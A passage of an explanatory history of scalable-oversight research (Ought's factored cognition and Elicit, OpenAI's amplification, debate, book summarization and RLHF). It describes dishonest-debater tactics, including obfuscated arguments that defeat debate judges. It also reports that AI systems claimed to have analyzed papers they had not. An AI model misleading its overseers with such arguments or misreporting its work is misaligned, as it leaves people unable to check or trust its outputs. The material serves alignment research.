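In the 2022 session, forum member Yonatan Cale raised a version of this problem when he suggested that the parts might themselves be misaligned. Ought answered that the parts could be smaller models, which have less capacity to hide a scheme, and that collecting feedback and testing for failures are easier on narrow tasks. Cale also worried that the combined system could be extremely effective at something its users didn't really want. Ought's answer was about the parts, so it didn't address Cotra's requirement that a group of aligned assistants also be aligned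 as a whole.

A larger difficulty is competition from end-to-end training, which adjusts the whole system to improve its final results. Ought conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single measure. A developer can take a system made of meaningful parts and adjust them all to raise the overall score, but soon nobody can understand the parts separately. Researchers in both computer vision and language processing had started with structured systems and then replaced them with end-to-end ones.

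Ought suggested that a process-based system might resist this pressure by having one part evaluate proposed changes and reject any that would improve results but blur another part's role. Ought acknowledged that this defense was fairly weak, since it protects only individual systems and needs a clear line between parts with understandable roles and parts without them. It thought that process-based systems were still ahead in 2022, but that this could change. It would be satisfied if most systems relied mainly on process by the time AI transformed the world.

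A commenter on the LessWrong version of Ought's post thought that limited human supervision might still be better used to specify the desired outcome than to design complicated processes. Ought had stayed close to amplification, at least in its theory. It said that the post contained almost no new ideas and that most of the credit for any new ones should go to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind.

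### Testing the method on research papers

In 2022 Ought released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source tool that helps developers find which step went wrong in a program made of many small steps. ICE records the input and output of each language model call and displays the calls as a tree. The developer can open any branch to read the exact text. An accompanying tutorial, the *Factored Cognition Primer*, taught programmers to build recursive question-answering and debate with language models.

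In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues used ICE to improve Elicit's answers about research papers. They first ran a simple program on papers for which they already had correct answers. When an answer was wrong, they looked through the record for the step that had failed. They split that step into smaller ones, gave it more context or rewrote its instructions, and ran the program again.

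Their starting point was the method Elicit already used, in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and another answered from it. The final programs did better on every task, using papers or questions set aside for testing:

| Task | Test cases | Elicit's existing method | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
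| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

For the first task, the program combined two approaches. One copied how the researchers would reason. It identified the groups in the trial, described each one, asked whether any looked like a placebo group, and then asked whether participants could have told which group they were in. The other asked whether each paragraph showed that there was a placebo, then combined the answers.

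The records in ICE showed that nearly all the improvement came from checking every paragraph. The approach that copied human reasoning repeatedly flagged that participants might have been able to tell which group they were in, so it classified the answer as unclear. Reppert and colleagues also tried a simple keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label". It got 45 of the 48 trials right (94%), compared with 47 for the program that made many language model calls.

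The keyword search was much worse at describing the placebo. It did so correctly for only 2 of 20 trials, compared with 6 for putting the paper into a single prompt and 13 for the final program. Information about a placebo is often scattered through a paper, so here it helped to rank the paragraphs and answer from several of them.

The question about sticking to treatment was harder, because papers describe this in many different ways. Elicit's existing method wrongly said 51 times that a paper didn't mention it, and each time the cause was that the method had picked the wrong paragraph. To choose paragraphs better, Reppert and colleagues asked a language model how likely it would be to respond to each one with the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". The score for a paragraph is

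exp((1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where x₁ to xₜ are the words or word fragments in that sentence and p is the probability the model gives to each of them after the ones before it. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. If there were just two, 0.9 and 0.4, the score would be √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. A low score means that the paragraph probably does contain an answer. With a suitable threshold, the program found 76% of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9%.

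The other big improvement came from adding examples of good answers to the prompt. Without them, the model might report that participants had complied well but leave out the figures. With both changes, accuracy on this task rose from 53% to 70%. But in 79 of the 135 cases the correct answer was that the paper gave no information, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 59%. Elicit's existing method scored lower than that, so it is a rather weak baseline.

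Adding more steps did not reliably help. In one version, the model reread the chosen paragraphs together and dropped unnecessary ones. This raised accuracy on listing experiments from 55% to 60%, but lowered it from 78% to 70% on identifying the groups and from 61% to 54% on questions about adherence to the treatment. A step that added missing context to each paragraph also had mixed results. The best program for these three tasks used neither step. It also did best on the questions about language-processing papers, so the improvements were not specific to medical trials.

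Reppert and colleagues said their programs helped mostly by making better use of long texts. This is useful engineering, but it is weak evidence for factored cognition, the idea that small steps can add up to hard thinking. Picking out the right paragraphs and supplying examples of good answers do not test that idea very severely.

The developers also had the correct answers throughout, so they could see when a program failed, and they kept the changes that improved its final results. They were therefore using outcomes to help supervise each step, on questions that people could already answer. Amplification is meant for questions without such answers. Ought presented the work as case studies in a method that models might one day carry out themselves. It listed better tools, more complex ways of splitting tasks, and distillation to reduce costs among the things still missing.

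### What Elicit kept of factored cognition

Ought described Elicit as "an implementation of factored cognition", which fits how the software worked in 2022. Its literature review combined about ten subtasks, including finding papers, answering a question from each abstract, identifying randomized trials and looking for criticism in later papers. Most were small jobs that a model could do without knowing much about the others. Stuhlmüller told Latent Space that the approach was "still the same" in many ways. He said that if good enough models had existed in 2017, Ought could have used them instead of people in its early experiments.

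But the people in those experiments had to work out how to split an unfamiliar question, often through several levels. In Elicit, Ought's engineers had mostly done the splitting beforehand, for one kind of work that researchers already did in explicit steps. This avoided the hardest part of the hypothesis, which was sensible for a product, but it means Elicit's popularity is little evidence of how far the method can go.

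In 2019, Ought concluded that it should study how to judge experts' answers when a malicious expert is trying to mislead the judge. Elicit mainly produced answers, and nobody in it played the malicious expert. The April 2022 plan did include some work of the older kind, such as breaking the assessment of a study's methods into separate questions and trying out debate on scientific claims. Ought also had a practical need for better checking, because about 10% of Elicit's one-sentence summaries misrepresented the abstract, a rate it called unacceptable. The remedies it was considering included debate and splitting up the checking, but also reinforcement learning from human preferences.

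Elicit also lacked the training loop of iterated amplification, which trains each new model on what a person and the previous model achieved together. Ought instead trained models for individual tasks, mostly on examples of good work.

### The spin-off

In September 2023, Ought turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff. Board members Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt decided to sell. According to the board, none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. Nonprofit lawyers advised them, and they had an independent valuation of the intellectual property.

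The board said the spin-off was the best way to pursue Ought's mission, because Elicit could raise money and grow as a company. It also considered the deal financially prudent for Ought, which received a stake in the new company. Elicit had already raised $9 million. It named Fifty Years, a venture capital firm, as the lead investor and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as one of the individual investors. More than 200,000 researchers were using Elicit each month, over 20 times as many as in August 2022.

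This was a change from April 2022, when Ought told a commenter that as a nonprofit it had no obligation to make a commercially successful product, and would pursue one only as far as doing so furthered aligned reasoning. The board did not discuss the staff's concern that a for-profit company would find it harder to balance research and product.

The board's stated reasons were about money and growth. At least two of its three members, Christiano and Evans, knew the research well, but the board did not say whether factored cognition worked, and nothing in its statement suggests that it was acting on a negative result.

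The board expected Ought to do very little for the next few years. It said Ought might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors. Ought's list of updates ends with the spin-off, and in September 2026 its home page still showed no newer work.

### Elicit in 2026

Elicit now sells research software and gets its money from investors and customers. In April 2024, Latent Space reported that Elicit's annual revenue had passed $1 million four months after launch. By June 2026, Elicit was working with seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, an interview with Stuhlmüller and Byun. Some of these customers use it to rank possible targets for new drugs, and others use it to justify a drug's price to regulators and insurers. Academics are still its largest group of users.

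The company still splits up tasks, but in a different way. After the spin-off, it built a fixed sequence for systematic reviews, in which the software searched for papers, screened them, extracted data and wrote a report. In spring 2025 it began rebuilding Elicit around AI agents that can choose their own steps. An agent now writes a short program in a language Elicit designed for this. The program might screen a set of papers and then extract data from each, and the software runs it exactly as written. Byun said this guarantees that document 9,999 goes through the same process as document 5.

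To show why this matters, Stuhlmüller said that Elicit's staff had recently asked several AI systems to analyze about 100 papers on the risks of a type of cancer drug. When the staff asked how many papers the systems had actually analyzed, general-purpose models answered that they had not done all 100. He blamed the way developers train such models, which rewards a report that looks right whether or not the model did the work. This was an informal test by a company with a competing product, but it is a clear example of the problem Ought had described in 2022.

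Elicit has since moved closer to amplification in that a model now decides how to split up the work, as Ought had hoped one eventually would. But the safety argument has become harder to make. Ought wanted to build systems from small models that people understood, so that little of the work would be hidden. Elicit's programs hand their steps to other AI agents, and Stuhlmüller said that all the models involved are trained on outcomes. Users can see which steps Elicit took, but much of the reasoning within each step is hidden.

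Stuhlmüller joked that he and his colleagues had been "young and naive" when they decided it was better to check the process. He thought their reasons had largely held up, but said it was still an open question how much of the solution was checking the process and how much was checking the results better.

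## How did OpenAI test amplification and debate, and what did the tests show?

OpenAI's researchers began by training models, the part of amplification that Ought had mostly not worked on. In 2018 they got iterated amplification to work on small algorithmic problems and showed that debate could help a weak image classifier. They then had people debate physics questions, and in 2020 reported a way of arguing for false answers that none of their debate rules could stop. The following year, OpenAI's alignment team used a simplified form of amplification to summarize whole books. Most of the summaries were worse than human ones, but labelers could train the model without reading the books.

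### Amplification on algorithmic problems

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five problems that a computer can solve exactly. In one, the model receives a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64, and has to compute where a number x ends up after k applications of the rule, written σᵏ(x). In another, it has to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The other three problems were evaluating a variable defined in terms of other variables, finding the label attached to a group of connected points, and adding up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern.

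No person did any of the splitting. A short program played the part of H and divided each question by a fixed rule. The rule for permutations was

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

To find σ¹³(x), the program queries the model for y = σ⁶(x), then for z = σ⁶(y), and looks up σ(z). At the start of training the model's answers are useless, but the program can work out second and third powers from lookups alone. Once the model has learned those, the program can use it to get correct answers up to the seventh power, then the 15th, the 31st and the 63rd.

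Distances in a network had no such formula. For these, the program collected two suggestions for the first step from a starting point toward the goal, at least one of them from the model. It used the model to estimate how far each was from the goal and kept the closer one, so answers could improve gradually.

Amplification and distillation ran at the same time rather than in alternating rounds. While the main model trained on the latest answers, the second model, which stands in for H, kept learning from new examples of the program's choices. The answers the main model had to imitate therefore improved as it did.

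The model trained with amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it.

These results provide little evidence about open-ended questions, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. The program always had a valid way to split the question, and every question had one right answer. The training questions also already covered all the subquestions that would come up, which a developer would otherwise have to arrange. The experiment tested whether a model can learn from a target that keeps changing, without correct answers to train on. Ought was trying to find out whether people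 can split up interesting real tasks, which this experiment did not test.

### Debates about images

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to identify digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in all, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits better fitted those pixels.

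| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar does not have to name a digit first | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The result in the last row is more impressive because an image counted as a success only if the honest debater beat all nine possible lies about it. The liar did much better when it didn't have to name a digit, because it could adapt its story to whatever the honest debater revealed.

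Both debaters were close to perfect players. Irving and colleagues used a search program instead of training them. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations and used the judge itself to see who would win. The experiment shows that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play very well. It does not show whether training would produce such players, or whether the advantage would hold in ordinary language, since the debaters in this game could not lie about a pixel.

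Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater could not refute a false claim of an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. Ought later had the same problem with its movie reviews, where no quote could show that something was missing.

OpenAI also built a website where two people, one honest and one lying, could argue about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The judge could not see the photograph, and each debater could reveal one pixel. For example, the honest player might say that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye, and the liar might answer that it is a blade of grass. The honest player can reply that grass would make the top or bottom of the rectangle green too. The liar has to keep inventing explanations until the two disagree about a single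 pixel, which the honest player then reveals. In informal games the honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues left proper tests for later.

### Debates between people

Those tests were much harder to pass. In *Writeup* (February 2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described debates they had run at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They compared training an AI system that knows more than its judge to hiring a physicist and paying by how good the answers look to someone who knows no physics. The physicist then has little reason to be careful. Rules that let the physicist earn more by being honest might also work for training the AI system.

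At first, debaters exchanged free-form statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read only one explanation. The workers tended to rush, but the debates also failed with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The team concluded that the rules were at fault. It stopped looking for a small statistical improvement and aimed instead for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, in at most ten minutes.

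Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding but little math. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same weight of water. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other used any trick they could to defend a wrong one.

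In the free-form debates, the dishonest debater's simplest trick was to ignore questions, pretend not to understand them, or reply with new ones, while repeating the most persuasive part of the argument. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore introduced fixed rounds. Each debater made two to four claims in an argument of at most 250 characters, and could then object to the opponent's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate, so the judge had to settle only a narrow point.

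But narrow points left out context, which made phrases easier to misuse. In a version of the ice puzzle, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the displacement of the ice alone, which does increase, or of the whole iceberg with its air, which does not. The debater could choose the first meaning when challenged on whether displacement increases, and the second when challenged on whether water spills over. The honest debater didn't have enough space to explain the switch.

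Cross-examination addressed this problem by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim, before the opponent knew which part would be attacked. If the copy says "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the inference that the water spills over, and if it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If copies give different answers, the judge sees the contradiction. People cannot be copied, so human debaters had to replay part of the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

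Cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In the complexity analogy, it also extended debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The rules kept changing through 2020, and by the end of the year they included these responses:

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoiding questions and changing the subject | Fixed rounds of claims and objections |
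| Setting a misleading framework that the opponent can only attack | Both debaters present their own arguments at the same time |
| Making true claims that together mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changing what a phrase means | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
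| Exaggerating confidence | Scores depend on the probabilities that debaters give |

The last change is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what turns out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic score removes that advantage. The expected scores are

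honest: 0.98 ln 0.98 + 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ −0.098
dishonest: 0.98 ln 0.9999 + 0.02 ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.184.

The honest debater now does better on average, because the rare failure costs the overconfident one so much.

### Obfuscated arguments

One tactic still worked after every change. An early sign of it appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Her dishonest argument relied on Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, and under the rules an argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it.

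In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they could apparently build arguments like this for every physics question they had been using. They called them obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, and a few faulty steps are enough to make the argument invalid. But the argument is long, and neither knows where the faulty steps are.

They gave a recipe in formal logic. Suppose F is false. The dishonest debater picks some claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, as far as anyone can tell, and argues:

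1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these statements is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each statement with two more, using new claims that are also about 50% likely to be true. This produces four statements after two levels and 1,024 after ten. Only one is false at each level, so any particular statement at the tenth level is about 99.9% likely to be true. In the physics debates, the extra claims were ones an honest debater might plausibly have made.

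Debate was meant to handle large trees by following a single path. An honest debater who knew where the error was could reach it in ten rounds by choosing the correct half each time, but one who had to guess would reach it only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

Checking steps at random hardly helps either. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one faulty step that nobody can locate, a judge who checks ten random steps has a 1% chance of finding it, and would need to check 500 to have an even chance. Random checks work better if the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. If it fails only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, ten random checks would find a faulty step in a bad argument at least about 65% of the time, and more checks would quickly raise that figure.

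A judge who rejected every long, fragile argument would also reject some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest argument, and it already had about 30 parts. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. The dishonest debater can also say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, without knowing where. An honest debater says the same about an obfuscated argument, so the judge sees nearly the same debate in both cases.

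The trouble arises because experts rely on experience. A physicist who has worked through hundreds of problems may recognize the right approach, but has to defend it to a layperson with a much longer argument, in which that experience is less useful. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a similar gap for AI, where a system's own computation may be short but the version that people can check is too long for the system to write out.

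### What the problem means for amplification

Amplification also builds large trees of steps that people can understand, so it faces the same danger even without a debate. According to a reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, someone may split a question into subquestions the model cannot answer. The resulting tree can look just like a good one, and people may have to unpack the whole tree to tell the difference.

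This can happen without anyone intending it. The model can only guess whether A is true in the example above. Having several copies of the model vote, the proposed defense against occasional mistakes, would not help because they all lack the same knowledge.

Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the problem, but concluded only that it "might be an important quantitative limitation" on debate and amplification. People might still be able to check arguments too large to understand unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used in training. In the complexity analogy, limiting the debaters to realistic computing power reduces what debate can solve from NEXP to MA, which covers only what a fast judge can verify from a proof of manageable length with the help of random checks. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified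 either by arguments this small or by arguments robust enough for random checks.

The researchers did not conclude that factored cognition is false. A question may have a correct tree of small steps even if no honest system can find or defend that tree. They also did not measure how often judges fell for obfuscated arguments. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Irving and others had raised the general worry years before. The tests added evidence that a few skilled people could construct hard cases in ordinary language, on questions chosen to be fairly simple. This shows that the problem is real, but not how common it would be with trained models.

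The finding did give them a reason to change methods. They wanted either a restricted kind of argument in which debaters could reliably find flaws, or a way to trust what models learn from data without an argument for each answer. For the second option, they were considering "learning the prior", also known as imitative generalization. They thought theory or experiments with models would probably be more useful than more debates between people. In 2025, others proposed new debate rules to deal with obfuscated arguments. A reader of the 2020 post asked whether obfuscated arguments were the main reason interest in amplification had fallen, but no one answered the question there.

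### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI kept working on splitting up tasks after this. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied the idea to novels averaging more than 100,000 words. The paper came out in September, eight months after Christiano left, but he was a co-author and had managed the team with Jan Leike.

A labeler needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The models, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Wu and colleagues therefore used a program to cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. This usually took four levels of summaries. At each step the model also received summaries of earlier parts of the book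 as context.

Labelers trained the model by writing sample summaries, either of single passages or of groups of earlier summaries, and by choosing the better of two summaries the model had written. OpenAI used these choices to train a reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. A single writing or comparison task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a whole book, because the labeler could work from summaries the model had already written.

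Wu and colleagues called their method a specific form of iterated amplification, with some simplifications. A fixed program split up the task, much as Ought's engineers did for Elicit. Training started with the smallest pieces rather than the whole tree. They also did not distill the result into a model that could summarize a book directly. That model would have had to take in a whole book at once, and it would not have saved much computation, since most of the computation went into summarizing the passages.

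The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of them in the training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Even its top-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* began with his election in 2008 and left out his childhood and marriage.

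Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed imitation in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters. Similarly, in a separate test on single passages, a smaller model did better when trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons than on 20,000 written summaries. Each comparison also took about a third as long to collect as a written summary. This supports Ought's decision to study the judging of answers.

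The method also set a record on BookSum, an existing test of book summaries. Wu and colleagues concluded that splitting tasks and learning from human feedback could be a practical approach to scalable oversight on long texts.

### How the errors built up

Summaries of whole books got much lower ratings than the summaries at any single step. Each level added its own errors to those from the levels below. For example, if every level kept 80% of what mattered, the summary after four levels would keep about 41%.

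The labelers could not correct this, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a faithful summary of a mistaken one could get a high rating. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labelers consult the original book might have helped, but the models could not take in enough text and the task would have become more complicated. Labelers also agreed less often about which summary was better when the source text was less coherent, so feedback became less reliable toward the top of the tree.

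Training on the upper levels brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on the summary combining them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. With more training on whole trees, the largest model got worse. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can usefully supervise the higher levels, which is what matters most for amplification.

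Some errors came from splitting the book into pieces. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to split up a book, instead of using fixed pieces, might avoid some of these errors. They were less hopeful about catching a love or resentment that grows through small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Ought had found the same weakness in its work on movie reviews, and Wu and colleagues cited its report when they wrote that nobody yet knew how many natural tasks people could split up.

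## Why did OpenAI's alignment team turn to human feedback and critique models?

OpenAI's researchers were using human feedback before they tested amplification, and they meant to build amplification and debate on top of RLHF. The larger changes came between 2020 and 2022, when the people who had proposed amplification and debate left and their successors began training models to criticize other models' work. Critique keeps amplification's idea of using AI to help people judge AI, but OpenAI used it without most of the splitting of tasks or the repeated rounds of training.

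### RLHF as a first step

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explained why he had worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020. He already expected simple versions of it to have problems, because judging the consequences of an action is hard, and he had long been interested in amplification as a remedy. But most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong later. Amplification and debate also need expensive judgments, so nobody could build them until the simpler method worked.

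The 2017 experiments addressed the objection that human feedback takes too much of people's time. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment, and their experiments with real people took 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

Christiano then hoped to apply RLHF to language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a first amplification prototype with them around the end of that year. He later called both schedules about 2.5 times too optimistic. An attempt in mid-2017 with an older type of language model did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, had a similar sequence in mind, with debate as the second step. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

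By 2020 the team had seven members and still put most of its effort into tasks that people could not judge unaided. Christiano described how it divided its work in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (2020):

| Share of effort | Work |
|---|---|
| 20% | Applying basic alignment methods to the API, the service through which OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 |
| 60% | Extending those methods to tasks too hard for people to evaluate, mainly summarizing long texts |
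| 20% | Conceptual research, and debates between people |

He expected successful ideas to move up this list, from concept to prototype to product. RLHF was at the top because it was the most mature part of the program.

Christiano valued his work on RLHF as well as his theoretical work. When asked in *AMA: Paul Christiano, alignment researcher* (2021) which work he was proudest of, he named two candidates. One was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The other was the line of theory that led him to iterated amplification and then to a clear understanding of its limits.

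### The change of leaders

Christiano took over the team after Irving left for DeepMind. He said in the AMA that he would probably have gone back to theory sooner if Irving had stayed. Under Christiano, the team improved RLHF until it seemed ready for use in products. Some members began applying it to products, and Ryan Lowe ended up leading that work as a separate team. Others started the project on summarizing books.

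Several more people left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the amplification and debate papers, co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, who had written with Irving about the need for experiments with people, also moved there. Christiano left in January 2021, mainly because he wanted to work on theory. By then, all three people who had proposed debate had left OpenAI.

Christiano said it was not completely a coincidence that he left when others did. Many of the people he used to talk with had left, so he had less to gain by staying. The departures had also shaken up OpenAI's safety work, so it felt like a good time to change his team's management, though he admitted this might be a rationalization.

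Losing these people must have affected which projects continued, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had rejected their ideas. The book project went on without interruption, and Christiano said in spring 2021 that he was still fairly enthusiastic about the team's work.

His successor was Jan Leike, who had worked at DeepMind and had been a co-author of the 2017 paper on RLHF. Leike had his own proposal for tasks that people cannot judge, called recursive reward modeling. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from ordinary reward modeling, which RLHF already uses. In the recursive version, the agent from one round helps the user give feedback in the next:

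R(k) = reward model fitted to the judgments of H, assisted by A(k−1)
A(k) = agent trained to maximize R(k).

Suppose you want to train an agent to write reports on companies' finances but can't tell whether a long report is accurate. You might first train a second agent to compare single figures with the accounts, a task you can check yourself, and then use its help to grade whole reports. The method assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues noted that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" may be as hard as answering the question. They thought also asking for an explanation would usually solve the problem.

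This is very close to amplification, since both methods alternate between giving a person better assistants and training a better model. In the basic form of amplification, the assistants help the person produce an answer for the model to imitate, while here they help the person grade the model's answers. Ought had made much the same switch in 2019, from factored generation to factored evaluation. Leike's arrival therefore changed the emphasis within one family of methods.

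### InstructGPT

The team's most visible result was a product, InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict text from the internet, so it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. Christiano was one of the main authors, though he had moved to ARC by the time the paper appeared.

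They trained the model in three stages, with a team of 40 contractors as labelers:

1. Labelers wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned to predict which response they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the model from the first stage to get high scores from the reward model, on about 31,000 prompts.

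Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Labelers preferred responses from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers chose InstructGPT's response 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where a response should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise in a question.

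These results show how well RLHF works when people can tell which response is better. Most of the customers' requests were not very hard to judge, so the results do not provide evidence about the problem amplification was supposed to solve.

InstructGPT was valuable to OpenAI because customers on average preferred it to GPT-3, and the fine-tuning took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Christiano had told potential recruits in 2020 that GPT-3's misalignment "matters to OpenAI's bottom line". OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to support RLHF that it did not have for debates about physics puzzles.

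ChatGPT's success came too late to explain the team's choices, but its release in late 2022 led to a dispute over the commercial value of RLHF. One commenter under Christiano's 2023 post thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's release had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was also much easier for the public to use. He thought that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The commenter later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose erratic behavior seemed to show what happened without RLHF, but this argument relied partly on guesses about how Microsoft had trained it.

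### The plan of August 2022

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the team's three-part strategy in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022): training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research.

OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence, but described it as "a core building block for the scalable alignment proposals that we're most excited about". Christiano had given RLHF nearly the same role five years earlier.

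The second part of the plan was for tasks that people cannot judge accurately, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. OpenAI wanted to use recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification for these, and its main direction at the time was recursive reward modeling. It gave four examples:

- A model that summarizes books can write chapter summaries for people who have to judge a summary of the whole book.
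- A model that browses the web can supply quotes and links, which make an answer's facts easier to check.
- A model can write critical comments on its own output.
- OpenAI was also putting together a set of coding tasks that people would find very hard to evaluate without help.

The first example shows that much of the apparent change was in the name. In 2021, Wu and colleagues described the book experiment as a form of iterated amplification, and a year later OpenAI listed it under recursive reward modeling.

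The third part was a bigger departure. OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would work for AI of any capability, and that finding one was probably very difficult. It proposed instead to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. People would increasingly review the system's research rather than do their own, and OpenAI believed that reviewing research is much easier than producing it. Leike and Ilya Sutskever later led the Superalignment team with a similar plan, as Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

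Iterated amplification needs delegation to keep improving people's work without limit, but under OpenAI's plan, assisted evaluation would only have to work until AI could take over alignment research. One or two levels of help might be enough for that. So someone who accepted the plan had little reason to hurry toward deep recursion, even if they believed it would work.

OpenAI admitted that the plan might fail because the least capable system that could usefully help with alignment research might already be too dangerous unless someone had aligned it first. It also warned that AI assistance could magnify subtle biases or weaknesses in the assistant.

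### Critiques of summaries

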